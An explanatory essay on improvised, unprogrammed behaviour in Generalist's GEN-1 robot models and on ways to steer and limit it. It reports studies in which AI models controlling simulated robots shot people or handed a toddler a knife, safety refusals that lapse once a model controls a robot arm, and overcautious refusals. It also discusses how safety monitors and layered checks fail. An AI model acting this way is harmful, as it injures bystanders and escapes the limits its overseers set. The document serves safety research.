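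RoboHorizon, a robotics site, writes in its otherwise enthusiastic article *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026) that emergent improvisation "raises the critical question of AI alignment", because a robot's creative solution might involve punching a hole in a wall for efficiency. The article cites no incident, test or researcher, and nobody has reported a GEN-1 robot doing anything like that. Still, the example illustrates the right worry, which is that a robot would reach its goal by a means the user would have forbidden, had the user thought of it.

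### The argument, premise by premise

Neither Generalist nor RoboHorizon spells the argument out, but both rely on something like this:

1. Nobody specified the action.
2. The action has physical consequences, and some of them are irreversible.
3. Whether the action is acceptable depends on wishes that nobody gave the robot.
4. So a robot can be competent at its task and still behave unacceptably.

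#### Nobody specified the action

Nobody specifies the actions of a learned policy. An engineer who trains GEN-1 to fold boxes doesn't program the fold, so if a lack of specification were a reason for concern, it would apply to ordinary folds as much as to recoveries.

A customer can inspect the demonstrations in the hour of robot data and object to a way of folding before the robot copies it, but nobody can do that for a movement that first appears when a washer goes crooked. That movement comes from other people's recordings or from the robot's practice, neither of which the customer has seen. The premise therefore holds in the narrower sense that the customer had no chance to approve the action.

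#### The consequences are physical, and some are irreversible

So far the stakes have been low, since GEN-1's robots mostly handle washers, shirts and cardboard at a table. On the other hand, Generalist writes that a robot that can recover by itself deals with a problem "before it gets much worse", without a person stepping in to prevent irreversible failures. For example, if a robot freezes while a glass is slipping from its gripper, the glass will break.

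Whether improvising is worth the risk depends on what a bad improvisation costs. Suppose a robot that stops and calls for help costs c in staff time. If it improvises instead, it fixes the problem with probability r, does damage costing H with probability q, and otherwise gives up and calls for help anyway. Improvising is cheaper on average if

(1 − r − q)c + qH < c, which means q < rc / (H − c).

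In a hypothetical case, a call costs $1 and r is 80%. If the robot risks damaging a $20 tray of parts, the highest acceptable damage rate is 4.2% of improvisations. For a $500 phone, the limit is 0.16%. A laboratory would need nearly 1,900 disrupted runs without damage to show that a robot stays below that lower limit.

The formula does not help when the harm is a crushed finger, because the factory saves the money while someone else loses the use of a hand. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who launched the research organisation Convergent Robotics in 2026, consider direct action on the environment the most dangerous property of such systems, because it often makes the consequences irreversible. They include delayed harm, such as when a robot hands a knife to a toddler without injuring anyone by its own movement.

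#### Acceptability depends on wishes the robot doesn't have

The best objection is that most of what people want is ordinary and already reflected in their behaviour. For example, people who pack phones don't force them into the case. A model trained on half a million hours of people handling things may have learned much of what people avoid without anyone spelling it out. This could be why the published recoveries look so sensible.

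A recording shows a person's movements but not whether they had permission to make them. People tidying their own kitchens can throw away an old envelope, but the same movement at an office desk might destroy a contract. Local rules cause a similar problem. If a car plant requires workers to send every dropped part for inspection, a robot that picks one up and inserts it would break that rule. The run would still count as a success unless the plant had defined success to exclude such cases.

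Demonstrations are also a poor way to convey prohibitions. An hour of correct kitting shows what to do with the parts, but it doesn't show whether something the demonstrator never did is forbidden or just never came up.

#### Competence and acceptable conduct

A sceptic can accept all three premises and still think "alignment" is just an inflated term for product safety. Power tools also do damage that their owners don't want, and manufacturers deal with it through testing, guards and liability.

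The sceptic is right about much of what GEN-1 does. A robot that crushes one box in a hundred has a defect, and calling it misaligned adds nothing. But the comparison with power tools is weaker when the product chooses how to do its task. A manufacturer can list the main ways a saw injures people, because a saw does one thing. The maker of an improvising robot would have to list responses to situations that nobody foresaw, and those responses are part of what it is selling. Alt and colleagues make a related point about safety standards for robots, which mostly cover the force of a collision and not the later effects of a robot's action. Unprogrammed behaviour is therefore a question of both product safety and alignment, and calling it an alignment question doesn't imply that the robot has desires of its own.

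Experiments with language models support the conclusion that competence isn't enough. *SayDo* (2026) compares how often models choose unsafe actions in a written version of a task and when controlling a robot. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the rates differed greatly between the two settings. The models mostly noticed the hazard but put the instruction first. GPT models had the opposite fault and were consistently cautious in certain kinds of scene, even when the test included a safe option or no danger.

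In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well in written versions of the same situations, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these are not real-world rates.

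A robot can therefore do harm because its model misreads the scene, or because the model reads the scene correctly and follows a harmful instruction anyway. Better perception would fix only the first problem. The models tested were all language models following written requests, whereas GEN-1 learns its task mainly from demonstrations, so the experiments give no estimate of how often GEN-1 would fail in either way.

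### Four kinds of failure

A robot can fail in several different ways when it does something nobody wanted, and these failures need different remedies. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the robot became more skilled and nothing else changed.

| Kind | What goes wrong | With more skill |
|---|---|---|
| Error of skill | The robot attempts something acceptable and fails | It happens less often |
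| Incomplete instruction | The robot does what the user asked, but the user left out something important | It continues |
| Unwanted side effect | The robot reaches the goal and spoils something else on the way | Clumsy accidents decrease, but damage that makes the task easier may not |
| Conflicting goal | The robot works towards an end that people don't share | It gets worse |

Dropping a washer while turning it is an error of skill, but a robot can also go wrong because its instructions are incomplete. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives a good example, set in an imagined care home in 2036, where a resident tells a robot, "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." The resident doesn't specify a temperature, and a bath that suits one resident could scald another. Even a robot with perfect control of the taps would still have to know who was getting in.

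Side effects are an old concern in AI safety. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed everyday robot behaviour in a 2016 paper, and the blog Conscious Entities (2016) summarised the concern as asking robots to stop knocking over the coffee and throwing away people's drafts. The spilled coffee could also be called the result of an incomplete instruction, since the user might have added "and mind the cup". In practice, though, a user can be expected to give a bath temperature but not to name every object in the room that should stay as it is.

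A conflicting goal is the hardest to recognise, because a system's behaviour alone rarely shows what it is working towards. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave language models control of a simulated robot whose only job was to deliver a package. In 20 of 30 runs of one scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker. Shooting him did not help the delivery, so the model seems to have acted on an aim nobody had given it. Some people might share the aim of protecting the worker, but few would want a delivery robot to shoot someone to achieve it.

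In 21 of 30 runs of another scene, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance, then carried on with the delivery. That looks more like a very serious side effect, because the model was pursuing the goal the researchers had set but gave too little weight to the person in the way. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone.

The public record of GEN-1 consists of errors of skill, outside disturbances and the robot's recoveries. Generalist describes no case in which a GEN-1 robot damaged something while recovering, followed an incomplete instruction to a bad result or pursued a goal of its own. This is only weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because the company chose the clips and hasn't described the failures. Side effects such as damage are the most likely to have gone unnoticed. For example, a robot could get an object into place by shaking a bag hard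 enough to crack what is inside, and nobody might find the crack until later.

### Hard cases

#### Missing before grasping

The robots that learned to miss an object before picking it up were imitating demonstrations that never marked the miss as a mistake. If the demonstrations count as the instruction, the miss fits best as the result of an incomplete instruction. It looks clumsy, but it isn't an error of skill, since a better imitator would miss more reliably. A miss that wastes only a second or two is just a data-cleaning bug, but imitation would also copy more dangerous habits, such as steadying a part with a hand too close to a blade. Barry's team could spot the misses because they are easy to see and serve no purpose. A risky shortcut that saves time would be harder to spot because it would look like good work.

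#### The paper over the bowl

GEN-1.5 had to take the sheet of paper off the bowl before it could put the block inside, which was harmless in a laboratory. In a kitchen, the paper might be keeping flies off the food, and in a workshop it might be a note from someone who wants the bowl left alone. In either place, the robot could make the same movement and do something its user didn't want.

The robot sometimes put the paper back, as a considerate person would, which undid most of the side effect. It was probably continuing a familiar human habit, but the reason needn't matter to a user who wants the bowl covered. However, the same habit may not suit other situations. A robot that had just put hot food in the bowl might lay the paper back on top of the food.

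GPT-5.6 was also clearing an obstacle when it shot the protester. Described only in terms of the task, both actions remove something that is in the way. What makes one harmless and the other monstrous lies outside the task. A language model has at least been trained on a great deal of writing about why people matter, whereas GEN-1.5 has learned mainly from people handling objects. Generalist hasn't reported how the model behaves when the obstacle is someone's arm.

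#### Sorting blocks unasked

Models that Generalist had fine-tuned only to place one block in one bowl sometimes sorted blocks by colour or category. Generalist calls this a "tendency to organize" and a general form of physical commonsense. Unlike with the other improvisations, the company mentions no obstacle or mishap, so the sorting counts as a recovery only if mixed blocks are considered a mistake.

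The sorting comes closest of the published cases to a conflicting goal, because it serves an end that nobody set. But "goal" may be too strong a word. The people in the recordings presumably tidied up often, and a policy that continues familiar sequences would go on to the next block without representing tidiness as an aim. An experimenter could look for a difference by making the sorting delay the task, for example by putting the block that the robot should move at the far end of the table and the unsorted blocks close to the gripper. If the robot regularly left its task to sort, the tendency would be competing with the task, whether or not it counts as a goal. Generalist doesn't say how often the robot sorted or whether it always finished its task.

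The harm depends on why the blocks were mixed. A child won't mind much, but a laboratory technician who had randomised the order of samples, so that nobody could guess which was which, would lose the experiment.

#### Joining in with someone else's work

Suppose an engineer is stacking cups at the robot's table and the robot starts adding cups to the stack. This is fine if the engineer wanted help, but it spoils the work if the engineer was counting the cups or testing how high the stack could go, even if the robot stacks them well. The robot lacks an instruction about whether to act at all, and no demonstration of stacking contains one.

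Unprogrammed behaviour becomes a practical concern with GEN-1.5. In some cases, Generalist reports, the robot can reproduce a task straight after a person does it by hand in front of its cameras. This is useful when the person means to teach. But while a human colleague would ask or wait for a nod before copying someone, a policy that responds to whatever the cameras record has no obvious way to distinguish a lesson from a person nearby doing their job.

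#### A falling object near a hand

The last case is hypothetical. A screwdriver slides off a shelf 20 centimetres above the table, and a worker's hand is underneath. The robot tends to reach for falling objects, so it reaches for the screwdriver. The screwdriver lands in 0.2 seconds, too soon for anyone to press a stop button. A gripper that starts 20 centimetres away must average 1 metre a second to reach it in time, or 2 metres a second if sensing and computing take half of that time.

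If the gripper hits the hand, a video wouldn't show what kind of failure occurred. The policy may not have detected the hand, which would be an error of skill. Or it may have detected the hand, but nothing in its training made the hand matter more than the screwdriver. The injury would then be a side effect, and a faster arm would make it worse. The right response may have been to let the screwdriver fall, but doing nothing is hard to learn from recordings of people at work, because someone who sensibly holds back looks much like someone who was too slow.

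### The case for a separate field

In 2026 two new organisations argued that robots like these need safety research of their own. Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking launched one of them, the Physical AI Safety Institute, with *The Case for Physical AI Safety*. They argue that an AI system trying to cause physical harm today must usually persuade a person to carry it out, and that a capable robot would remove that obstacle. By their count, companies that build general-purpose robot models and humanoid robots have raised more than $18.7 billion, while dedicated funding for the safety of such models, as far as they know, "rounds to zero". They also think progress is possible now, because methods for examining and adjusting language models from the inside have already worked on some robot models.

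Alt and colleagues agree, and answer several objections. One is that work on self-driving cars has already solved the problem. They reply that a car stays safe mostly by avoiding contact, whereas a robot that handles things has to make contact constantly. Another is that customers won't buy unsafe robots. They point out that employers have introduced technologies that severely harmed workers before regulation caught up. They propose publishing selectively to address the worry that safety methods also speed up capabilities.

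Some robotics researchers share the concern. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports on a *Science Robotics* paper by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, who think alignment efforts are "falling dangerously short" in robots. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) calls the field formative and notes that many of the worst failures are too dangerous to stage in the real world, a difficulty that chatbot researchers don't face to the same degree.

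Safety training for language models may not carry over to the robots they control. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) covers 864 trials with six models on a real robot, and concludes that refusals in chat don't persist when the models control a robot. GEN-1 would have even less safety training to carry over, since Generalist trained it almost entirely from scratch on recordings of physical work.

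The Physical AI Safety Institute concedes some reasons for doubt. It accepts that frontier AI systems could currently get people to act for them more easily than they could control a robot. It knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such harmful goals without a long conversation first, and it calls the idea that embodiment could lead to general intelligence speculative. Another reason for doubt is that both organisations are seeking support. The phrase "rounds to zero" also leaves out decades of work on robot safety, which the institute describes as rich but almost entirely limited to narrow tasks.

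Their threat models don't fit GEN-1 very well either. The institute worries about robots that take orders in plain language, which a malicious user could talk into doing harm. Barry told Automated that Generalist has done only "a little bit" with language, so anyone wanting to misuse GEN-1 would probably have to train it with harmful demonstrations.

The institute also sets aside ordinary task failures, reasoning that developers must fix them to have a product they can sell. This division of labour is sensible, but it excludes nearly everything in GEN-1's public record. The institute worries about a model that does very well in evaluations and then causes unexpected harm in use. GEN-1 has success rates of 99%, achieved with an unpublished number of improvised recoveries. It is a better candidate for that worry than the models that fail one time in five, because customers have much less reason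 to keep watching it.

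## How improvisation can be steered and limited

A customer who no longer watches a robot depends on limits set beforehand. Generalist's *GEN-1* announcement promises better ways to steer the model but doesn't describe any. Several methods exist elsewhere, but most of them risk removing useful improvisations along with unwanted ones.

### Fine-tuning and improvisation

GEN-1.5 improvised more after fewer fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters once using a batch of task data. If Generalist is right that a lightly adapted model keeps "a broader repertoire of behaviors" from pretraining, more steps would give customers a robot that follows the demonstrated method more closely and predictably but has fewer other ways to deal with a stuck part.

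GEN-1.5 finished its tasks more often after ten steps of fine-tuning than after none, but Generalist measured only completion rates and published no count of improvisations or unwanted actions. The company also describes skills learned without fine-tuning as more brittle than fine-tuned ones, so the least fine-tuned model doesn't handle every unexpected situation best.

In principle, a laboratory could measure the trade-off with a simple experiment. It would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, put every copy through the same disruptions, and count the recoveries, untaught actions and instances of damage.

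The amount of fine-tuning may also help explain why Generalist saw less improvisation in GEN-1. Adapting GEN-1 to new tools changed its parameters at least sixteen times as much as ten steps of fine-tuning changed GEN-1.5's. But GEN-1.5 also had different pretraining, and Generalist may have calculated the two changes differently.

*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) provides independent evidence of a related trade-off. It fine-tuned a policy, pretrained on 117 simulated tasks, for a new task. With more steps, the policy got worse at other tasks, and it performed poorly when the new task involved different objects, positions or camera angles. Too many steps could even make it worse in situations from the fine-tuning data. The study didn't examine improvisation, but a robot that can't handle an object in a new position is unlikely to recover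 after dropping one.

Parameter merging, the remedy in the paper's title, mixes the model from before fine-tuning with the model from after it. In its simplest form,

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the two sets of parameters and α is a number between 0 and 1. A manufacturer could treat α as a dial between the general model and the specialised one. Nobody has shown that GEN-1 has a setting at which the useful improvisations remain and the harmful ones disappear.

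Predictable behaviour can also do damage. A robot with only one way of putting an object into a bag may keep pushing when the object gets stuck, which could break something fragile like a wine glass.

### Cloth and glass

Suppose a robot packs orders into bags. When an item catches on the rim, the robot lifts the bag and shakes it, much as the robot in the Forbes story did with the plush plant. This is fine for a tea towel, but if the item is a drinking glass, the customer wants the robot to ease it in, or put the bag down and call someone.

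The robot first has to be able to tell which item it has. If the towel and the glass arrive in identical boxes and the sensors register no difference, the policy will be as likely to shake the glass as the towel, however good its training. In that case, the robot needs another clue, such as the item's weight, a label or a message from the order system.

### Correcting the demonstrations

Barry's fix for the hose task, two hours of extra recordings, could also help with the glass. If each example takes 20 seconds, two hours gives 360 recordings of people easing snagged glasses into bags. The team should also record people shaking snagged towels, or the model may learn to stop shaking altogether.

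Unlike the hose, which needed an extra action, the glass requires the robot to leave out the shake. Deleting every shake from the task data won't necessarily prevent it, because the robot may have learned to shake bags in pretraining. Barry told Automated that the team wants to be able to say "don't do that, but do do this" without deleting the whole dataset, and is still learning how. The robots that learned to miss before grasping had the same problem.

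New demonstrations make the robot more likely to respond gently, but it could still shake a glass object. If the 360 recordings include tumblers and wine glasses but no glass Christmas ornaments, the robot might treat an ornament as a toy. Testing helps only with the kinds of glass tested.

Someone also has to collect the corrections once the robot is at work. Barry said customers generally aren't interested in training a supplier's robot, and many warehouses barely have an internet connection, let alone one that can carry large amounts of robot data. Generalist is trying to design its product so that customers see their own robots improve when they contribute data. If Generalist succeeds, a packing company that noticed the breakages could correct the shake itself.

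### Penalising breakage

Reinforcement learning can discourage an action by lowering its reward. For example, a robot might earn 1 for each item it gets into the bag and lose λ for each item it breaks. Suppose shaking gets a snagged glass into the bag 95% of the time and breaks it 10% of the time, while easing it in works 85% of the time and breaks nothing. The average reward is 0.95 − 0.1λ for shaking and 0.85 for easing. Easing earns more only if λ is greater than 1, so with a penalty of 0.5, training would still favour shaking.

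Another option is to set a limit on breakage and train the robot to pack as many items as it can within that limit. This avoids having to choose a penalty for breaking a glass, but the limit has to apply specifically to bags that contain glass. If one snagged bag in 50 contains glass, and shaking breaks the glass one time in ten, a robot that shakes every snagged bag will break something in only 0.2% of them and so meet an overall limit of 1%.

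*ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps the task reward and the safety constraint separate in this way. One of its tests uses a simulated mobile robot in rooms with hazards such as fragile collections and dangerous equipment. A vision-language model scores each step against a written safety rubric, and a separate network, the safety critic, helps train the policy to satisfy the constraint. The only ground-truth safety labels used in training mark whether each run as a whole was safe.

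For the packing robot, someone would have to supply that information by checking the glass. Otherwise, an attempt that left a hairline crack in a glass inside a closed bag would count as a success. A team could practise with plastic dummies containing accelerometers, which would save a lot of glassware and also detect violent shakes even when nothing broke.

Even a well-chosen penalty covers only the harm that someone thought to measure. A robot penalised for broken glass may still spill a jar of paint. If the penalty is very high, the robot may also learn to avoid breakage by leaving every snagged bag alone, so the packing doesn't get done.

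### Telling the robot not to shake

A language instruction adds an input to the policy, so that a = π(o, l), where l is the instruction. This could solve the problem of the identical boxes, because an instruction such as "This one is glass, so don't shake it" can include information that the cameras can't capture. A customer could also change the instruction in seconds, without another night of training.

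GEN-1.5 accepts language alongside video and other sensor data. Barry told Automated that adding language makes a system "very steerable". But Generalist argues that many physical actions are easier to show than to describe. With GEN-1.5, a worker could show the robot how to ease a glass into a bag just before it packs one. This would give the robot a better response to copy but wouldn't rule out the shake.

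Some robot models follow instructions very badly. *OGAM* (2026) gave four vision-language-action models 87 instructions made by recombining familiar objects and actions. A language model judged 24 of them feasible, and human reviewers agreed with 85% of its 87 judgments. OpenVLA, an openly available model, completed none of the 24. In 43 of the 87 runs it performed or attempted a task from its training instead. For example, it handled a bowl when an instruction mentioned a plate, because it had learned to put the bowl on the plate. The other three models didn't follow any of the 87 instructions.

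Harmless requests also led to hazards in 13 of OpenVLA's runs. It tipped over a wine bottle three times, dropped a bowl from a height, and left a stove on after being asked to put a rack in it. Such a model might respond to "don't shake" by shaking if its training always paired the word "shake" with that movement. GEN-1.5 may do much better, but Generalist has not published a test of whether it follows prohibitions.

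*HazardArena* (2026) has a suitable format for such a test. It pairs safe and unsafe scenes that require the same motor skill, so a model can't pass just because the unsafe movement is difficult. For the packing robot, the pair would be a snagged towel and a snagged glass in otherwise identical bags. The test should also fail a robot that shakes neither, because it has lost a useful recovery.

### Limits outside the model

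The methods so far change what the model is likely to do. An external limit changes what the robot is able to do. The policy proposes an action a, and a separate controller replaces it with the nearest permitted one:

a′ = the action in S closest to a,

where S is the set of actions that respect the limits on speed, force, acceleration and workspace. If the proposed action is already in S, it passes through unchanged.

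Suppose the robot shakes a bag 5 centimetres each way, three times a second. If the motion is smooth, its peak acceleration is

(2πf)²A = (2π × 3)² × 0.05 ≈ 17.8 m/s²,

or nearly twice the acceleration due to gravity. A limit of 5 m/s² would reduce the shake at that rate to about 1.4 centimetres each way, while a gentle lift at 2 m/s² would be unaffected.

The same limit would also stop the robot from shaking a towel properly. The order system should therefore set the limit for each item, since the warehouse already has a record of what it is shipping. The controller could allow 20 m/s² for cloth and 5 m/s² for glass. For this job, I would trust an acceleration limit based on the item's barcode more than written instructions to the model.

 

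A robot could still open its gripper and drop the glass on a concrete floor, or slowly tip the glass out, without exceeding any limit on the arm. A cap on gripping force would stop it from crushing the glass but might let the glass slip. If the order system has the wrong item on record, the controller will apply the wrong limit every time.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for separate limits even on well-trained models. Training can make unsafe actions rarer, but without separate limits, nothing prevents the motors from carrying out an unsafe action the model produces in an unfamiliar situation. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, similarly calls for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, including zones around people that the arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. Generalist hasn't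 said whether the undisclosed components around GEN-1 include such safeguards.

### Layers that take context into account

Barez also explains why limits on movement aren't enough. Pouring from a kettle involves the same tilt and flow whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A controller that checks only movement can't distinguish these two cases, or a bag of towels from a bag of glasses.

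He co-wrote *Beyond alignment* with eight others (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026). The paper, published in *Science Robotics* in April 2026, proposes several safeguards that each take context into account. GRASP Lab summarises three lines of defence. Developers would give the AI explicit written rules, sometimes called a constitution. They would put safety checks at several stages of the system, so that one failure is less likely to compromise all of it. They would also train the models on data that includes information about safety.

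For the packing robot, the written rules might include "Do not shake fragile items". A check before the lift could compare the planned movement with the contents of the order, and another could stop the arm if the bag started to swing too fast. The training data could include examples of snagged glasses, with the safe responses labeled. The written rule would be the hardest to apply to GEN-1, which has no published way of accepting such rules.

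Two other papers show what the checks could look like. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), by a group that includes some of the same researchers, uses a vision-language model to write safety rules on the spot from what the robot sees. The researchers compare this with rules written before deployment and with a filter that only avoids obstacles. On-the-spot rules could protect a glass nobody mentioned in advance, if the model recognises it as glass.

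*LEASH* (2026) adds checks at the task, action and commit stages for robots whose plans come from a general-purpose AI model. The planner and all three checks use the same safety policy. This keeps them consistent, but if the policy leaves out fragile items, all three checks will miss risks to them.

Extra checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous shakes and their misses are independent, only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. But if all the checks misclassify the same one glass in twenty as plastic, at least 5% will get through, and adding a fourth check that relies on the same camera won't help.

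Speed is another difficulty, because GEN-1.5 issues 100 movement commands a second. If a large model needed one second to judge a scene, the robot would receive 100 more commands and shake the bag three times before the check finished. Slow checks therefore work better for deciding what is allowed before the robot starts, and simple checks for stopping it partway through.

### Google DeepMind's safety benchmark

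Google DeepMind introduced a test of such oversight, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models on 30 July 2026. The system's two main parts are a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans the task and talks to people, and a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. The reasoning model calls the other model as a tool, as a chatbot might call a calculator.

ASIMOV-Agentic tests the reasoning model's supervision. For example, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It also tests whether the model monitors its surroundings (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

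DeepMind's launch posts don't give scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refer readers to a separate technical report. They do include a chart of results on two other safety benchmarks, one on following safety instructions and one on detecting nearby people. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists the chart's figures:

| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
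| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The improvement over ER 1.6, which was only a few months old, is very large. But at 93.0%, about one answer in fourteen is still wrong, and the figure doesn't separate false alarms, which waste a few seconds, from missed people, who may get hit. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and restarted it once the area was clear, but they don't say how many times they tried.

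Google DeepMind doesn't present these models as sufficient protection. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written about the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another may cover. It also says that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the models for safety-critical work.

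ASIMOV-Agentic would also need to be adapted to test improvisation. A reasoning model can refuse a request to shake a glass. But if it approves "pack this glass" and the glass then snags, the policy may start shaking the glass without making a new request that the reasoning model could refuse. The reasoning model would have to detect the shaking and stop it. Monitoring the surroundings might cover this, but the launch posts don't describe such a case.

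*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, raises a broader limitation. ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model behaves, but it doesn't certify the whole robot or establish what the robot may do at a particular site. Warehouses may differ, for example, on whether robots can shake bags near people, and no general benchmark can determine each site's rule.

### Rules for movements nobody can list

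Safety rules for industrial robots don't generally require a list of every movement. ISO 10218:2025, the main international standard, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, including the gripper and the objects it handles. The company that installs the robot assesses the hazards and reduces them with measures such as guards, speed and force limits, and sensors that stop the arm when someone comes too close.

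An improvising robot can fit this approach if the installation is safe for any movement the limits allow. The assessor has to consider what happens if the robot swings a glass at the highest permitted speed, and where the pieces would go if it broke, but doesn't have to predict the shake itself. This works well inside a fence but is harder at a shared bench, where limits low enough to make every possible movement safe may make the robot too slow to be useful.

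Safety functions have to be far more dependable than a learned model's benchmark scores suggest the model is. Engineers often build them to performance level d of ISO 13849, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This failure rate can't be compared directly with a score of 93.0%, but it shows why the emergency stop shouldn't depend on the network that packs the bags.

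The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Manufacturers must also consider hazards they can foresee from a machine's intended evolution.

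Whether a shake breaks these rules depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. "Put the item in the bag" arguably includes shaking the bag, while "push the item into the bag on the belt" doesn't. A broad definition leaves more room for improvisation but gives the manufacturer more hazards to assess. It is also unclear how well "self-evolving" describes a policy whose parameters stay fixed after sale, since it can produce an unfamiliar movement without having changed.

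### Who is liable

If an improvised movement injures someone, several companies may share responsibility. Barez names the user, the robot's manufacturer and the company that trained the model as candidates, and writes that the courts haven't tested product liability and consumer protection laws in these situations. Responsibility is even harder to assign for a Generalist robot, because the company supplies the model and the gripper but buys the arms. Another firm may install the robot, and the customer may have recorded some of the demonstrations.

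The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so the developer of a defective AI model can be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence but normally has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be sound.

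These rules would help a worker cut by flying glass. They wouldn't compensate the warehouse for the glass, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The warehouse would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law, and suppliers can use contracts to shift responsibility. DeepMind, for example, tells prospective testers that they are responsible for using its models and any equipment safely.

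It may be hardest to decide whether a movement that usually helps is a defect when it causes harm. A manufacturer could argue that shaking snagged bags prevents far more trouble than it causes. The injured worker could reply that an inexpensive acceleration limit would have prevented the accident with glass while keeping the benefit for cloth. The robot's command log would show whether such a limit was in place, which is much easier to establish than why the network shook the bag.
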